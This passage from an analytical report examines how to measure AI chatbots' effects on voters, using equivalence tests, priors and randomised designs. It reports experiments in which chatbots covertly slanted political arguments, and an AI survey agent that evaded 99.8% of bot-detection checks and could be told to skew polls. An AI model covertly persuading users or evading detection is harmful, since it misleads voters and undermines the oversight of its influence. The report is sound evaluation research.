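If everyone was exposed, there is no unexposed group to compare them with. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which an advertisement appeared to 95% of a website's American visitors, so the researchers had to use visitors from other countries as a comparison group. If a developer changes how its chatbot discusses politics for all users at once, the only comparison group is people who use another chatbot or none. They may differ from the chatbot's users in age, education or interest in politics, and their poll answers may change for reasons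 that don't apply to those users.

Comparing the same people before and after the change avoids that problem, but the news also changes over that time. If support for a tax falls by 2 points in the month after a chatbot becomes more critical of it, the cause could be the chatbot, a bad budget or a politician's speech.

AI models may also change during a study. Even Velez and colleagues, who ran their own platform, changed it partway through to increase exposure, so their average effect combines periods with different exposure rates. On a commercial platform, the developer can replace the model or edit its instructions without telling researchers, who could then mistake the result for an effect of repeated use.

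Waiting for long-term results creates a similar problem. By the time Hackenburg and colleagues did their ten-month follow-up, developers had released newer models. The result is still useful, but an evaluator who applies it to a newer model has to assume that the model's effect would fade in the same way.

### Why usage data mislead

A developer that records millions of political conversations still cannot see how its users vote. Even if it could, comparing them with other voters would not isolate the chatbot's effect, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. If 52% of them would have supported a candidate anyway, compared with 50% of other voters, the comparison would show a 2-point difference even if the chatbot had no effect. That difference is ten times as large as a true effect of 0.2 points.

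Adjusting for age, education and past votes would help, but could miss why someone started the conversation. A lifelong Democrat who is beginning to doubt the party may ask a chatbot about the Republican candidate and then vote Republican. In data on past votes and chatbot use, the chatbot would appear to have changed the person's mind, even though the doubts came first.

Lewis and Rao show how easily such differences hide a small effect. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't see it, that gap is 600 times as large as the break-even effect.

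Gordon and colleagues tested whether very detailed data could solve the problem. They used 663 Facebook advertising experiments, which typically included about seven million people each. In every experiment, Facebook had randomly withheld the advertisements from a control group, so the researchers had a good estimate of the true effect. They then tried to estimate the effect without the control group, by comparing eligible people who had seen the advertisements with eligible people who had not.

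They used more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including interests, past activity and predicted likelihood of responding. One method, matching, compared people who had similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement. The other used machine learning to adjust for differences in both exposure and the outcome. Their results give the "lift", which is the percentage increase in an action among people who saw the advertisement:

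| Typical outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing a web page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding an item to a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying something | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the median estimate was nearly five times the true median with machine learning and about 13 times with matching. The 2023 version of *Close Enough?* reports that the typical estimate for outcomes like purchases differed from the experimental result by 62 percentage points.

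The main problem was that Facebook used an automated auction to choose who saw each advertisement, and did not keep all the information that affected the outcome. Its system also aimed to find people likely to respond. Nobody selects chatbot users this way, so the bias in political data may be smaller. But the effects evaluators are looking for may also be much smaller than a 5% increase in sales, and developers have no record of most of the reasons people ask about politics.

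Usage data do not reliably reveal covert persuasion either. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion did not detectably reduce the number of messages people sent, so a company tracking only user activity would not have noticed it.

Complaints might not reveal much more, because people cannot report a falsehood they do not recognise. In the contest between chatbots and human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

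Outside researchers usually have less data than companies do. Brennen and colleagues note that social media platforms have withdrawn much of the large-scale data that researchers once used to study what people saw online. Better access would help measure exposure, but it would not remove the differences between people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot and those who do not.

### How effects spread, cancel out and replace each other

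Even a randomised experiment can give the wrong population-level effect if the people in it influence one another, which researchers call interference. Suppose an experiment gives a persuasive chatbot to a random half of a town's voters, and it moves them 2 points towards a candidate. They repeat its arguments to the other half, who move 1 point. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 1 point, but the town has moved 1.5 points on average.

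Interference can also make an effect look too large. If non-users reacted against the campaign and moved 1 point the other way, the comparison would give an effect of 3 points, although the town had moved by only 0.5. In both cases, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

When opposing campaigns both use AI, their effects can cancel out across the population even though many people change their minds. *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, from 404 Media, reports that in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot promoting Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. If one million likely Trump voters talked to the first chatbot and 2.6 million likely Harris voters talked to the second, the population's average opinion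 would barely change, even though 3.6 million people had had a persuasive conversation.

The chatbots could still have power even if their effects cancelled out, because the balance could end as soon as one side stopped using them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying both sides could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The result of a balanced election would not show how much influence such a company had.

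The effect of AI also depends on what it replaces. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if a campaign used chatbots to reach people it would otherwise have ignored, the immediate effect would be about 12.8 points per conversation. If chatbots replaced professional canvassers and reached the same people, they would add only 5.9 points. After five to ten months, the chatbots' advantage over human persuaders of all kinds had shrunk to 1.5 points.

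Usage data record a chatbot conversation but not the canvasser's visit it replaced. Replacing canvassers with chatbots can also change how well-informed people are without changing the vote. Some of the chatbots in these experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. Switching to AI could therefore have the same effect on the vote in two campaigns while leaving voters better informed in one and misled in the other.

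### Why repeated exposure is so hard to study

Cunningham's suggestion that many small influences add up is hard to test, as research on partisan media shows. According to Baum and colleagues, studies of people's ordinary viewing tend to find larger effects than experiments do. But the viewing studies usually cannot separate the effect of watching a channel for years from people's tendency to choose channels they agree with.

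Baum and colleagues tried to test accumulation directly. In one part of their experiment, they randomly assigned 1,194 people to read an article supporting marijuana legalisation in the style of MSNBC, one opposing it in the style of Fox News, or one about grocery shopping. A week later, they assigned everyone an article again. The two assignments produced nine groups, none larger than 148 people, so the results were extremely imprecise. The effect of reading two Fox-style articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of reading one.

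They then calculated how many people a study would need to distinguish the effect of two Fox articles from the effect of one. Even if the second article was as persuasive as the first, the study would need about 3,700 people per combination of articles, or 33,083 people to test all nine combinations, 18,379 to test five, and 11,028 to test three.

It is optimistic to assume that the second article works as well as the first, because people have already heard some of the arguments. If the second article added only half as much, a study would need four times as many people, or about 44,000 even with three groups. Baum and colleagues conclude that experiments of a realistic size cannot determine whether the effects of partisan media accumulate unless researchers make strong assumptions.

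Open conversations with a chatbot are more persuasive than a short article, so researchers could test the effect of a second conversation with far fewer people than they would need to study covert persuasion. If half of the 0.034 SD effect that Velez and colleagues found came from the first four weeks and half from the second four, a simple comparison would need about 54,000 people per group to detect what the second four weeks added. The effect could therefore have accumulated slowly even though their weekly surveys showed no visible upward trend.

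### When the survey answers come from AI

All these calculations assume that real people answer the questions, which AI has made less certain. 404 Media reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys. It evaded 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect automated responses, and Westwood found that someone could instruct such an agent to change a poll's results.

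A few fake respondents could distort a poll of a close race. If 15 of 1,500 respondents were AI agents that always chose the same candidate, they would raise that candidate's share by half a percentage point and change the lead by one point. Westwood's study shows what an AI agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many survey respondents are already automated. A growing number of fakes would distort trends more than a steady number, because the growth could look like a change in public opinion.

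AI respondents can also distort persuasion experiments, most of which recruit participants online. If some participants have an AI agent take part for them and the persuasive message doesn't affect its answers, the measured effect will be too small. If the agent imitates a person changing their mind, the measured effect will be too large. Random assignment doesn't prevent either error, because it makes the groups similar at the start but doesn't ensure that their members are people.

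### Slow harms without a baseline

A gradual loss of trust is harder to measure than a change in votes, because people may not agree on what to measure until trust is already falling. For example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that users misjudged authenticity in 52% of cases, but there is no comparable figure from before AI-made images were common, so the finding cannot show whether people had become worse at telling what was real.

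Even where a good baseline exists, slow changes are easy to miss at first. If AI lowered trust in elections by half a point a year, two surveys of 1,000 people taken a year apart would have almost no chance of detecting it, since their minimum detectable effect would be about 6 points. Surveys every year for a decade would probably reveal the decline. But by then people would have lived through several elections, political scandals and changes in the economy. Researchers could not tell from the surveys alone how much of the decline was due to AI.

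## How can no effect be told apart from an effect too small to detect?

A study cannot show that AI persuasion has exactly no effect, but it can show that any effect is smaller than a stated size. For example, the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion rules out a large effect on opinions about basic income, but not a smaller one that could still decide a close vote.

### Why an insignificant result proves little

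A result is statistically insignificant if chance alone could plausibly have produced it. That can happen because a treatment does nothing, or because the study was too small to detect what it does. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. If one treatment had been better by the amount they considered worthwhile, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. They found none and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the data were compatible with a gap of 20 percentage points in cure rates.

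The same mistake can hide a treatment that works. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect, but when researchers combined the trials, the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized this benefit.

In the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, a result gained and lost significance while the estimate barely changed. Some weeks after the researchers had switched off the slanted chatbot, its estimated effect in four successive weekly surveys was 0.062, 0.067, 0.083 and 0.060 SD. Only the third estimate was significant. Anyone who looked only at significance would think the effect had disappeared, come back for a week and disappeared again.

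A larger study helps, but it can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. Every estimate has some uncertainty, so a range of plausible effects that includes zero also includes small effects on either side. Adding participants narrows the range but never shrinks it to a single point. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, concludes that researchers can only ask which effects the data exclude. Many researchers instead rely on a statistically nonsignificant result, as did almost all of the 108 articles in one psychology journal that had used the words "no effect" by August 2016.

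### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect that matters. A study can't pass an equivalence test merely by being small, because a small study has too little data to contradict this assumption.

The researcher first fixes the smallest effect that matters, before seeing any results. This gives two margins, one on each side of zero, since an effect in the unexpected direction might matter too. After the study, the researcher computes a 90% interval:

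**90% interval = estimate ± 1.645 × standard error**

If the whole interval lies between the margins, the data exclude every effect that matters. If any part of it lies outside, they don't.

Although most studies report 95% intervals, a 90% interval is enough to keep the risk of wrongly dismissing an effect that matters to at most 5%, the usual standard for a significance test. If the true effect were exactly at the upper margin, the whole interval would fall below that margin only 5% of the time. If it were exactly at the lower margin, the whole interval would fall above that margin only 5% of the time. The true effect can't be at both margins, so the two risks don't add up to 10%.

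Lakens illustrates the test with a study in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. Other researchers repeated it with 184 people and found a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. They set the margin at 0.384 points, an effect that the original study would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting. The 90% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.25 points, so the data exclude effects as large as the margin.

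The political scientist Carlisle Rainey recommends the same method for claims about politics. Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, calls an insignificant estimate quite weak support for a claim of no effect, and shows how a 90% interval can make the claim persuasive or reveal that it lacks support. Rainey (2013), in *Testing Hypotheses of No Meaningful Effect*, gives the example of a theory that only certain negative messages about candidates reduce turnout. The data could not exclude a reduction as large as 9%, which is too large to call negligible.

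### What the covert persuasion experiment excludes

On the three-question opinion index, the estimate of 0.034 SD by Velez and colleagues has a standard error of 0.018, so the 90% interval is about 0.004 to 0.064 SD. On the yes/no question about $1,500 a month, the 1-point estimate and its standard error of 1.36 give an interval of about −1.2 to 3.3 points. Whether the experiment shows that the effect is negligible depends on the margin:

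| Measure | 90% interval | Smallest effect that matters | Do the data exclude it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion index | 0.004 to 0.064 SD | 0.1 SD | yes |
| Opinion index | 0.004 to 0.064 SD | 0.05 SD | no |
| Yes/no question | −1.2 to 3.3 points | 5 points | yes |
| Yes/no question | −1.2 to 3.3 points | 1 point | no |

None of the four hypotheses that the team registered in advance named a smallest effect that matters, so these margins are only illustrations.

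A margin of 0.1 SD may be less strict than it sounds. The open conversation moved the index by 0.36 SD and the yes/no question by 21 points. If covert persuasion moved the two in the same proportion, 0.1 SD would correspond to about 6 points in a referendum. Evaluators who care about votes should therefore state the margin in votes.

The 90% interval for the result on the index lies just above zero, and the 95% interval just touches zero, so this is not really a null result. An effect can be too small to matter and still probably be real, and large studies often find such effects.

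The estimate of 0.034 SD is also smaller than the study's own minimum detectable effect. With a standard error of 0.018, that minimum is about 0.050 SD for a two-sided test, which can detect effects in either direction. The team used a one-sided test, which can detect only movement towards the side that the chatbot argued. For such tests, Rainey (2025) gives a rule of thumb of 2.5 standard errors, or 0.045 SD here. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a repeat of the experiment with a two-sided test would miss it about half the time.

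The estimate is still useful. The minimum detectable effect is most useful for planning a study. Rainey argues in *Carlisle's Blog* that once the results are in, the interval contains all the relevant information. Here the interval shows that an effect above 0.064 SD or 3.3 points is unlikely, and that an effect of 1 point is entirely plausible.

These limits apply to people assigned to the covert chatbot, so an evaluator has to convert them to a share of all voters before comparing them with an election margin. Suppose a fifth of voters used a chatbot that covertly favoured one side. An effect of 3.3 points among them would shift 0.66% of all voters, more than the 0.4% who would have had to switch to change the 2024 presidential result in Wisconsin. An effect of 1 point would shift 0.2%, which would have been enough only in the closest contests. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of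 the size they found could matter in a close election.

The experiment would need to be much larger to rule out a 1-point effect. If the true effect were zero, the final survey would need about 41,000 people, instead of 2,566, to have an 80% chance of doing so. If the true effect were half a point, it would need about 117,000, because the estimate would usually be much closer to 1 point.

### Could the study have found an effect at all?

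The intervals account only for chance. If participants had ignored the chatbot or clicked through the survey at random, the estimate would also have been close to zero, and the interval would not have revealed the problem.

Drug trials have the same difficulty. Guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. Many trials lack it, and established drugs for depression and anxiety often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. So if a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, it may be that neither drug worked in that trial rather than that both did.

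One solution is a trial with three groups, which get the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. The established drug is a positive control. If it beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect of that size, so a poor result for the new drug is more informative.

The covert persuasion experiment had the same structure, with the open conversation as the positive control. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, which shows that these participants could change their minds about basic income and that the survey questions could detect the change. This rules out some explanations for the small covert effect, such as fixed opinions or badly worded questions.

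The positive control doesn't show that the study would have detected a small effect, because the open conversation's effect was ten times as large. The survey also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, so the control can't show how well the survey would have detected an effect that had already had days or weeks to fade.

The social media pilot is a closer match in some ways. Its effect of 0.17 SD shows that a separate weekly survey could detect a hidden slant in conversations on the platform. But because the researchers paid people to discuss social media, the pilot doesn't show what happens when the topic hardly comes up. An ideal positive control would have an effect about as large as the smallest one that matters, and would reach people in the same way as the treatment being tested. Finding one would be expensive, since someone would first have to run a very large study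 to prove that it works.

The FDA also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less incentive to run a trial carefully than those who hope to find one, because most mistakes make a difference harder to detect. For example, researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to worry about patients who skip their pills or were never likely to respond. They still have to avoid mistakes that make the data noisier, since a wider confidence interval is harder to fit between the margins.

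A developer testing its own model for persuasion usually hopes to find no difference. Weak instructions, bored participants or a topic on which nobody will change their mind would all make that result more likely. Lakens thinks independent replication is the only real answer to a sceptic who doubts that a study was run competently.

### How much should earlier campaigns count?

A 90% interval uses only the data from one study, but researchers also have other evidence. Bayesian analysis includes that evidence in a prior, which describes how likely each size of effect seemed before the study, and then updates the prior with the new data. The prior matters less when the data are more precise.

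Two people can read the yes/no result of about 1 point and draw different conclusions because they started with different priors. One knows the research on campaigns and thinks that persuasion rarely does much, so her prior gives a two-thirds chance that the effect is within 1 point of zero. The other thinks that chatbots are too new for old research to be much of a guide, so his prior gives a two-thirds chance that it is within 10 points of zero. If both priors are bell curves centred on zero, her best estimate after reading the result is about 0.35 points, with a 21% probability that the effect is greater than 1 point, while his is about 1 point, with a probability of almost 50%.

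After the experiment, though, they agree that an effect above 5 points is very unlikely. Even he gives it a probability of only about 0.1%. But their views on a 1-point effect still depend heavily on what they believed before.

Good evidence supports the sceptic's prior, mainly the experiments that found little or no effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Simon and Altay add that commercial advertising also has weak effects, with a 1% increase in spending typically raising sales by about 0.1%.

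Those who expect larger effects from AI reply that most of this research concerns messages people didn't ask for, and that chatbots are much more persuasive than advertisements in controlled tests. Sceptics can answer that persuasion experiments have always found larger effects than appear in the real world. Velez and colleagues make this point about their own results.

Both sides have a case because the campaign evidence applies to some parts of the problem better than others. It is a good guide to how hard it is to get voters' attention and how far rival messages cancel out, but a poor guide to what happens once somebody has chosen to ask a chatbot about a ballot measure. The controlled tests are more relevant there, although their estimates should be lowered somewhat because the participants were paid.

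Some of the sceptics' evidence about repetition is also compatible with an effect. People tend to believe claims more after hearing them repeatedly. Simon and Altay doubt that this matters much outside the laboratory, because the effect disappears when people distrust the source. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. But people may trust an assistant they have relied on for years.

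Researchers sometimes compare two hypotheses using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one predicted the data than the other. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, recommends Bayes factors, along with intervals and power calculations, for distinguishing evidence against a theory from data that are too weak to judge it. The Bayes factor depends on which rival hypothesis is compared with "exactly zero". The yes/no result favours "exactly zero" by nearly 6 to 1 if the rival is the wide prior, but by only 1.1 to 1 if it is the narrow prior, which is practically no evidence.

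Simonsohn (2015) explains in *Accepting the Null* that, in a Bayesian analysis, a small estimate more easily counts as support for no effect when the rival hypothesis predicts larger effects. A claim that such an analysis "supports no effect" may therefore mean only that the effect was smaller than the rival hypothesis predicted.

### Who decides what is too small to matter?

The choice of margin often determines the result, and researchers can't make that choice from statistics alone. In drug development, regulators often set the margin. Psychology has no comparable regulator, so Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people in each group, that margin would be about 0.41 SD.

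This is a reasonable way to plan research, and Lakens says it doesn't show that smaller effects are meaningless to everyone. But it would be a bad way to judge whether a chatbot is safe, because a developer who tested only 100 people per group could dismiss a 21-point swing, like the one from the open conversation, as too small to matter.

One alternative is to use an election's winning margin as the threshold, since an effect matters if it changes who wins. But nobody knows the margin in advance, and across hundreds of races some will be extremely close. A threshold low enough to protect every race would be a handful of votes, and no study could rule out an effect that small. A more practical version would estimate how many past elections a given shift would have reversed, then set the threshold by how many reversals the public could tolerate.

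Another option is to compare AI with a form of persuasion that society already accepts, such as a campaign advertisement. The average presidential advertisement in 2016 moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions on basic income by about the same amount. But the 90% interval for the covert effect reaches about 0.09 points, so the experiment can't rule out that covert persuasion is stronger than an advertisement.

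Advertisements are also a poor benchmark because their own effect is hard to detect. When a new drug is compared with an established one, the FDA requires the margin to be no larger than the smallest effect that the established drug reliably has. An advertisement may have no reliable effect in a presidential race, which would leave no basis for setting a margin. AI persuasion with the same effect as an advertisement could also still be harmful, especially if it is hidden or comes on top of the advertising.

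A welfare measure would instead be based on how much better or worse off people are. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and it persuades 0.1% of them to stop taking a medicine they need. Few would call harm to those 100,000 people negligible. If the same number changed their minds about basic income after reading accurate arguments, many would see no harm. A welfare measure can therefore justify a tiny margin for dangerous falsehoods and a wide one for honest political argument. But somebody has to put a value on a misled voter or a loss of trust, and people disagree about politics partly because they disagree about such values.

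These approaches give different margins because they concern different harms. An election authority would naturally start with winning margins, and a health regulator with welfare. Developers shouldn't set the margin alone, because a wide margin makes their models easier to release. Campaigners against AI have an incentive to choose a margin so narrow that no model could pass the test. Whoever decides should publish the margin and the reasons for it before the study starts. Developers should then publish the full interval, so that anyone who disagrees can apply a different margin to the same data.

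### Checking the claim that AI had no effect in 2024

A reader can test any claim of "no effect" with a few questions. Applied to the 2024 elections, they give these answers:

1. What effect does the claim concern? The reviews looked mostly at fake content and national results. "AI had no effect" would also cover chatbot conversations, local races and trust in elections, about which they had much less evidence.

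2. Did anyone estimate the effect? Altman and Bland advise checking first whether "no evidence" simply means no information. The main reviews counted content rather than votes, so there is no interval to compare with a margin.

3. Which effects does the evidence exclude? Only large ones, such as a swing of ten points towards one side.

4. Did anyone fix the smallest effect that matters in advance? The reviews didn't set one.

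5. Would the method have found an effect if there had been one? A count of viral fakes can't detect private persuasion. There was also no positive control, such as a campaign known to have changed votes, to show what a real effect would have looked like in the same data.

6. How much of the conclusion comes from earlier research? Most of it does, and that research is a better guide to advertisements than to chatbots.

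The claim that AI had no effect fails this test, but the evidence supports Simon and Altay's more modest claim that the outsized effects people predicted did not happen.

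## Which randomised studies could measure the effect in real populations?

Four kinds of randomised study could each measure part of the population-level effect. In the most direct kind, the company that provides an assistant keeps a random share of users on a reference version and compares them with other users. The two largest precedents, both on political advertising, ruled out large effects but not smaller ones that could still decide a close election.

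| Design | What researchers randomise | What it estimates | Obstacle it overcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider-run comparison | which version of the assistant a user gets | the effect of one version rather than another on its users | users differ from non-users |
| Encouragement | who gets an invitation to use an assistant for political questions | the effect of use on people who respond to the invitation | researchers can't make people use an assistant or stop them |
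| Two-stage | the share of people treated in each town, then which people | effects on treated people, on their neighbours and on whole towns | interference |
| Dose and follow-up panel | how many conversations people have, and when | how effects accumulate and fade | most experiments last one session |

### Comparisons run by the provider

When a company releases a new assistant, it could leave a few per cent of users, chosen at random, on a reference version. A separate survey organisation would then question both groups about politics over several months.

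The result depends on which reference version the study uses for comparison. If the reference is the previous model, the study measures only the effect of what changed between the two, and both could slant the same way. If the reference refuses political questions, users may take them to a rival chatbot. The closest approximation to a world without AI persuasion is probably the same model with neutral political answers, although people will disagree about what is neutral.

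Meta and a group of academics ran a similar study before the 2020 American election. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe how Meta replaced all political advertisements in some volunteers' feeds with other advertisements for six weeks. For another group of Facebook users, Meta removed only the political advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data about people. A control group, whose feeds were unchanged, saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week on Facebook. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed all the groups before and after.

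Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to take part. About 194,000 consented and 75,000 completed the first survey. Some went into other experiments, which left 36,906 for this one, and 27,608 of those answered the final survey. The Instagram sample was somewhat smaller.

None of the nine main outcomes, which included political knowledge and vote choice, changed detectably. The 95% intervals excluded changes in turnout above about 0.7 percentage points. When all political advertisements were removed, they also excluded changes in the gap between Trump and Biden above about 2.7 points. (The article gives these limits as 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points", but its variables are shares of people.) A 2.7-point shift among all voters in 2024 would have reversed the presidential result in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

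Allcott and colleagues also could not rule out that Facebook advertisements were much more cost-effective than television advertisements. Their results were compatible with a return of 30 net votes per $1,000 on Facebook, whereas an earlier study had estimated about six for television.

The other precedent, *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023), needed no volunteers. The researchers worked with Acronym, a left-leaning organisation that spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump in five battleground states. In February 2020 Acronym randomly chose registered voters who would see none of its advertisements. After the election the researchers looked up who had voted and compared turnout between the 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and the 287,735 in the control group.

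Eight months of advertising changed average turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12). The 90% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.14 points, so the result passes an equivalence test with a margin of a third of a point. But the minimum detectable effect was about 0.34 points, partly because the control group was small. The experiment was only as precise as one with about 490,000 people in each group. So a company that keeps only a small share of users on the reference version loses much of the precision that its large user base could provide.

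The two experiments measured different effects. Meta removed nearly all political ads from people's feeds, whereas Acronym's control group still saw other advertisers' political ads. According to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of Facebook spending on federal races over the period, although its share among the voters it targeted was presumably higher. A company that alters one chatbot would likewise measure what that chatbot adds when many others are available.

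The main practical difficulty in a chatbot study would be surveying enough people about their votes. At the response rates in the Facebook experiment, researchers would have to send about 82 million invitations to get the 157,000 people per group needed to detect a half-point effect.

A provider-run comparison also fails if users influence one another, or if one version drives people away and the researchers survey only those who stay. To avoid the second problem, researchers should follow everyone they assigned to a version, including people who stopped using the assistant.

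A company could go further and withhold the assistant altogether. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2024) removed people's access to the platforms and found that this reduced political participation, mainly online. People who lost access to Facebook also knew less about general news. A similar experiment with a chatbot would measure its total effect on users but could not separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of losing a source of information.

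### Inviting people to use an assistant

Researchers who have no agreement with a company can still encourage a random half of a sample to use a chatbot for political questions, leave the other half alone and survey both.

There is room to increase voters' use of chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots around the 2024 general election to find information relevant to their choice. Far fewer use them to decide how to vote. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that, before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of British voters had done so and one in seven were open to it.

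Suppose 13% of the uninvited group use a chatbot for politics and 33% of the invited group do. The sample then contains 13% who would use one anyway, 67% who won't use one even if invited, and 20% who use one only because of the invitation. If the invitation changes nothing for the first two kinds of people, the whole difference between the groups comes from the 20%:

**intention-to-treat effect = 0.20 × effect on people who respond to the invitation**

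Rearranging this gives the estimate:

**effect on people who respond = intention-to-treat effect ÷ change in the share using the assistant**

If 20% of the invited group respond and the group as a whole ends up 0.4 points more favourable to a policy, the effect on those who responded is 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 points. Velez and colleagues used the same division to estimate the effect of covert arguments on the people those arguments reached.

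Besides random assignment, the division requires four assumptions:

- The invitation changes how many people use the assistant.
- It affects opinions only by getting people to use the assistant. This fails if an invitation to discuss politics also makes people follow the news, or if existing users start using the assistant more.
- Nobody uses the assistant less because of the invitation.
- One person's invitation does not affect another person's opinions.

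An experiment on social media shows that the assumption about opinions can easily fail. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five left-leaning video creators from August to December 2024. Some of the 4,716 participants got only recommendations, some got $1 for each creator they followed, and some could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. The quizzes had by far the largest effect on viewing.

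The researchers also invited some people to follow creators who never discussed politics. This placebo group became more conservative than people who got no invitation, probably because the quizzes increased total time on social media by about 10% at a time when right-leaning content was doing well there. Comparing the groups following left-leaning creators with the placebo group helped separate the creators' effect from the other effects of the invitation. The difference in policy attitudes was about 0.1 SD. A chatbot study could similarly invite a third group to use the assistant for recipes or travel.

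This design becomes extremely expensive when the invitation does little to increase chatbot use. If using a chatbot moves people by 5 points and the invitation raises use by 20 percentage points, the invited and uninvited groups differ by 1 point, and the study needs about 39,000 people in each. If the invitation raises use by only 5 percentage points, each group needs about 627,000. A smaller increase in use also magnifies bias. If the invitation itself shifted opinions by 0.1 points, it would add 0.5 points to the estimated effect in the first case and 2 points in the second. Stronger incentives help, but quizzes like those used by Chmel and colleagues could cost up to $180 per person, or about $7 million for an invited group of 39,000.

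The estimate also leaves out people who already use chatbots for politics, who account for most of the exposure in ordinary life, so an evaluator can't calculate the total effect by multiplying the estimate by the number of current users. If researchers rely on self-reported use and invited participants exaggerate theirs, the effect will look smaller than it is.

### Randomising towns

In the earlier example of interference, comparing chatbot users with their neighbours gave an effect of 1 point, although the whole town had moved by 1.5 points. Researchers can measure the full 1.5-point effect by randomising whole towns and comparing treated towns with untreated ones.

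A two-stage design also measures how the effect spreads. As *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change* (2021) describes it, researchers first randomise the share of people treated in each cluster, such as a town, and then randomly choose whom to treat within it. They can then measure the effect on neighbours by comparing untreated people in treated towns with people in towns where nobody was treated. The clusters could also be groups of friends in a social network, if researchers can see who is connected to whom.

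In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues studied the effect of Facebook advertisements on Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. Before the vote, the transparency group Borde Político bought advertisements reporting how much irregular spending federal auditors had found in each municipality. The researchers randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have 0%, 20% or 80% of their electorate targeted, and randomly chose which neighbourhoods within them to target. They measured the effect using official vote counts, so they didn't have to ask people how they had voted.

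Where auditors had found little or nothing wrong, the advertisements helped the party in power:

| Share of municipality targeted | Gain in targeted neighbourhoods | Gain in other neighbourhoods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2 to 3 points | negligible |
| 80% | 7 to 8 points | almost as large |

In the municipalities with 80% targeting, a comparison between neighbourhoods would have missed nearly all of the effect. A provider-run comparison could miss a chatbot's effect in the same way if users pass on its arguments.

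The size of the Mexican effect is much less certain than its pattern. Only about 15% of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of an advertisement, so most of the effect would have had to spread socially, such as through conversation. Allcott and colleagues converted the result to 23 votes per 1,000 advertisements shown, with a standard error of 14. Their own study had a standard error of about 0.2 votes using a broad definition of presidential advertising.

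Experiments on towns are imprecise because people in the same town tend to vote alike, so each extra person surveyed there adds little information. The usual correction is:

**effective sample = people surveyed ÷ (1 + (people per town − 1) × ρ)**

Here ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between towns. Suppose researchers survey 2,000 people in each of 100 towns, and ρ is 0.01, so support typically varies between towns by about 5 points. The 200,000 answers give as much information as 200,000 ÷ 21, or about 9,500, independent ones. The minimum detectable effect is 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 if the researchers had randomised individuals. Surveying ten times as many people in the same towns would barely help, because the effective sample can never exceed 10,000.

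Including more towns and adjusting for past election results would both help. Even if that adjustment reduced the unexplained variation between towns to about 1.6 points, a study using official vote counts would need about 980 towns in each group to detect a 0.2-point effect. Varying the share of people treated in each town makes the average effect harder to detect. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that designs better able to identify effects on neighbours have less power to detect the average effect.

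The design assumes that influence stays within towns. That may be reasonable for a dispute over a local mayor, but arguments about a national election spread online. If people in treated towns persuade friends in untreated towns, opinions there shift too and the estimated effect is too small.

### Repeated conversations and delayed surveys

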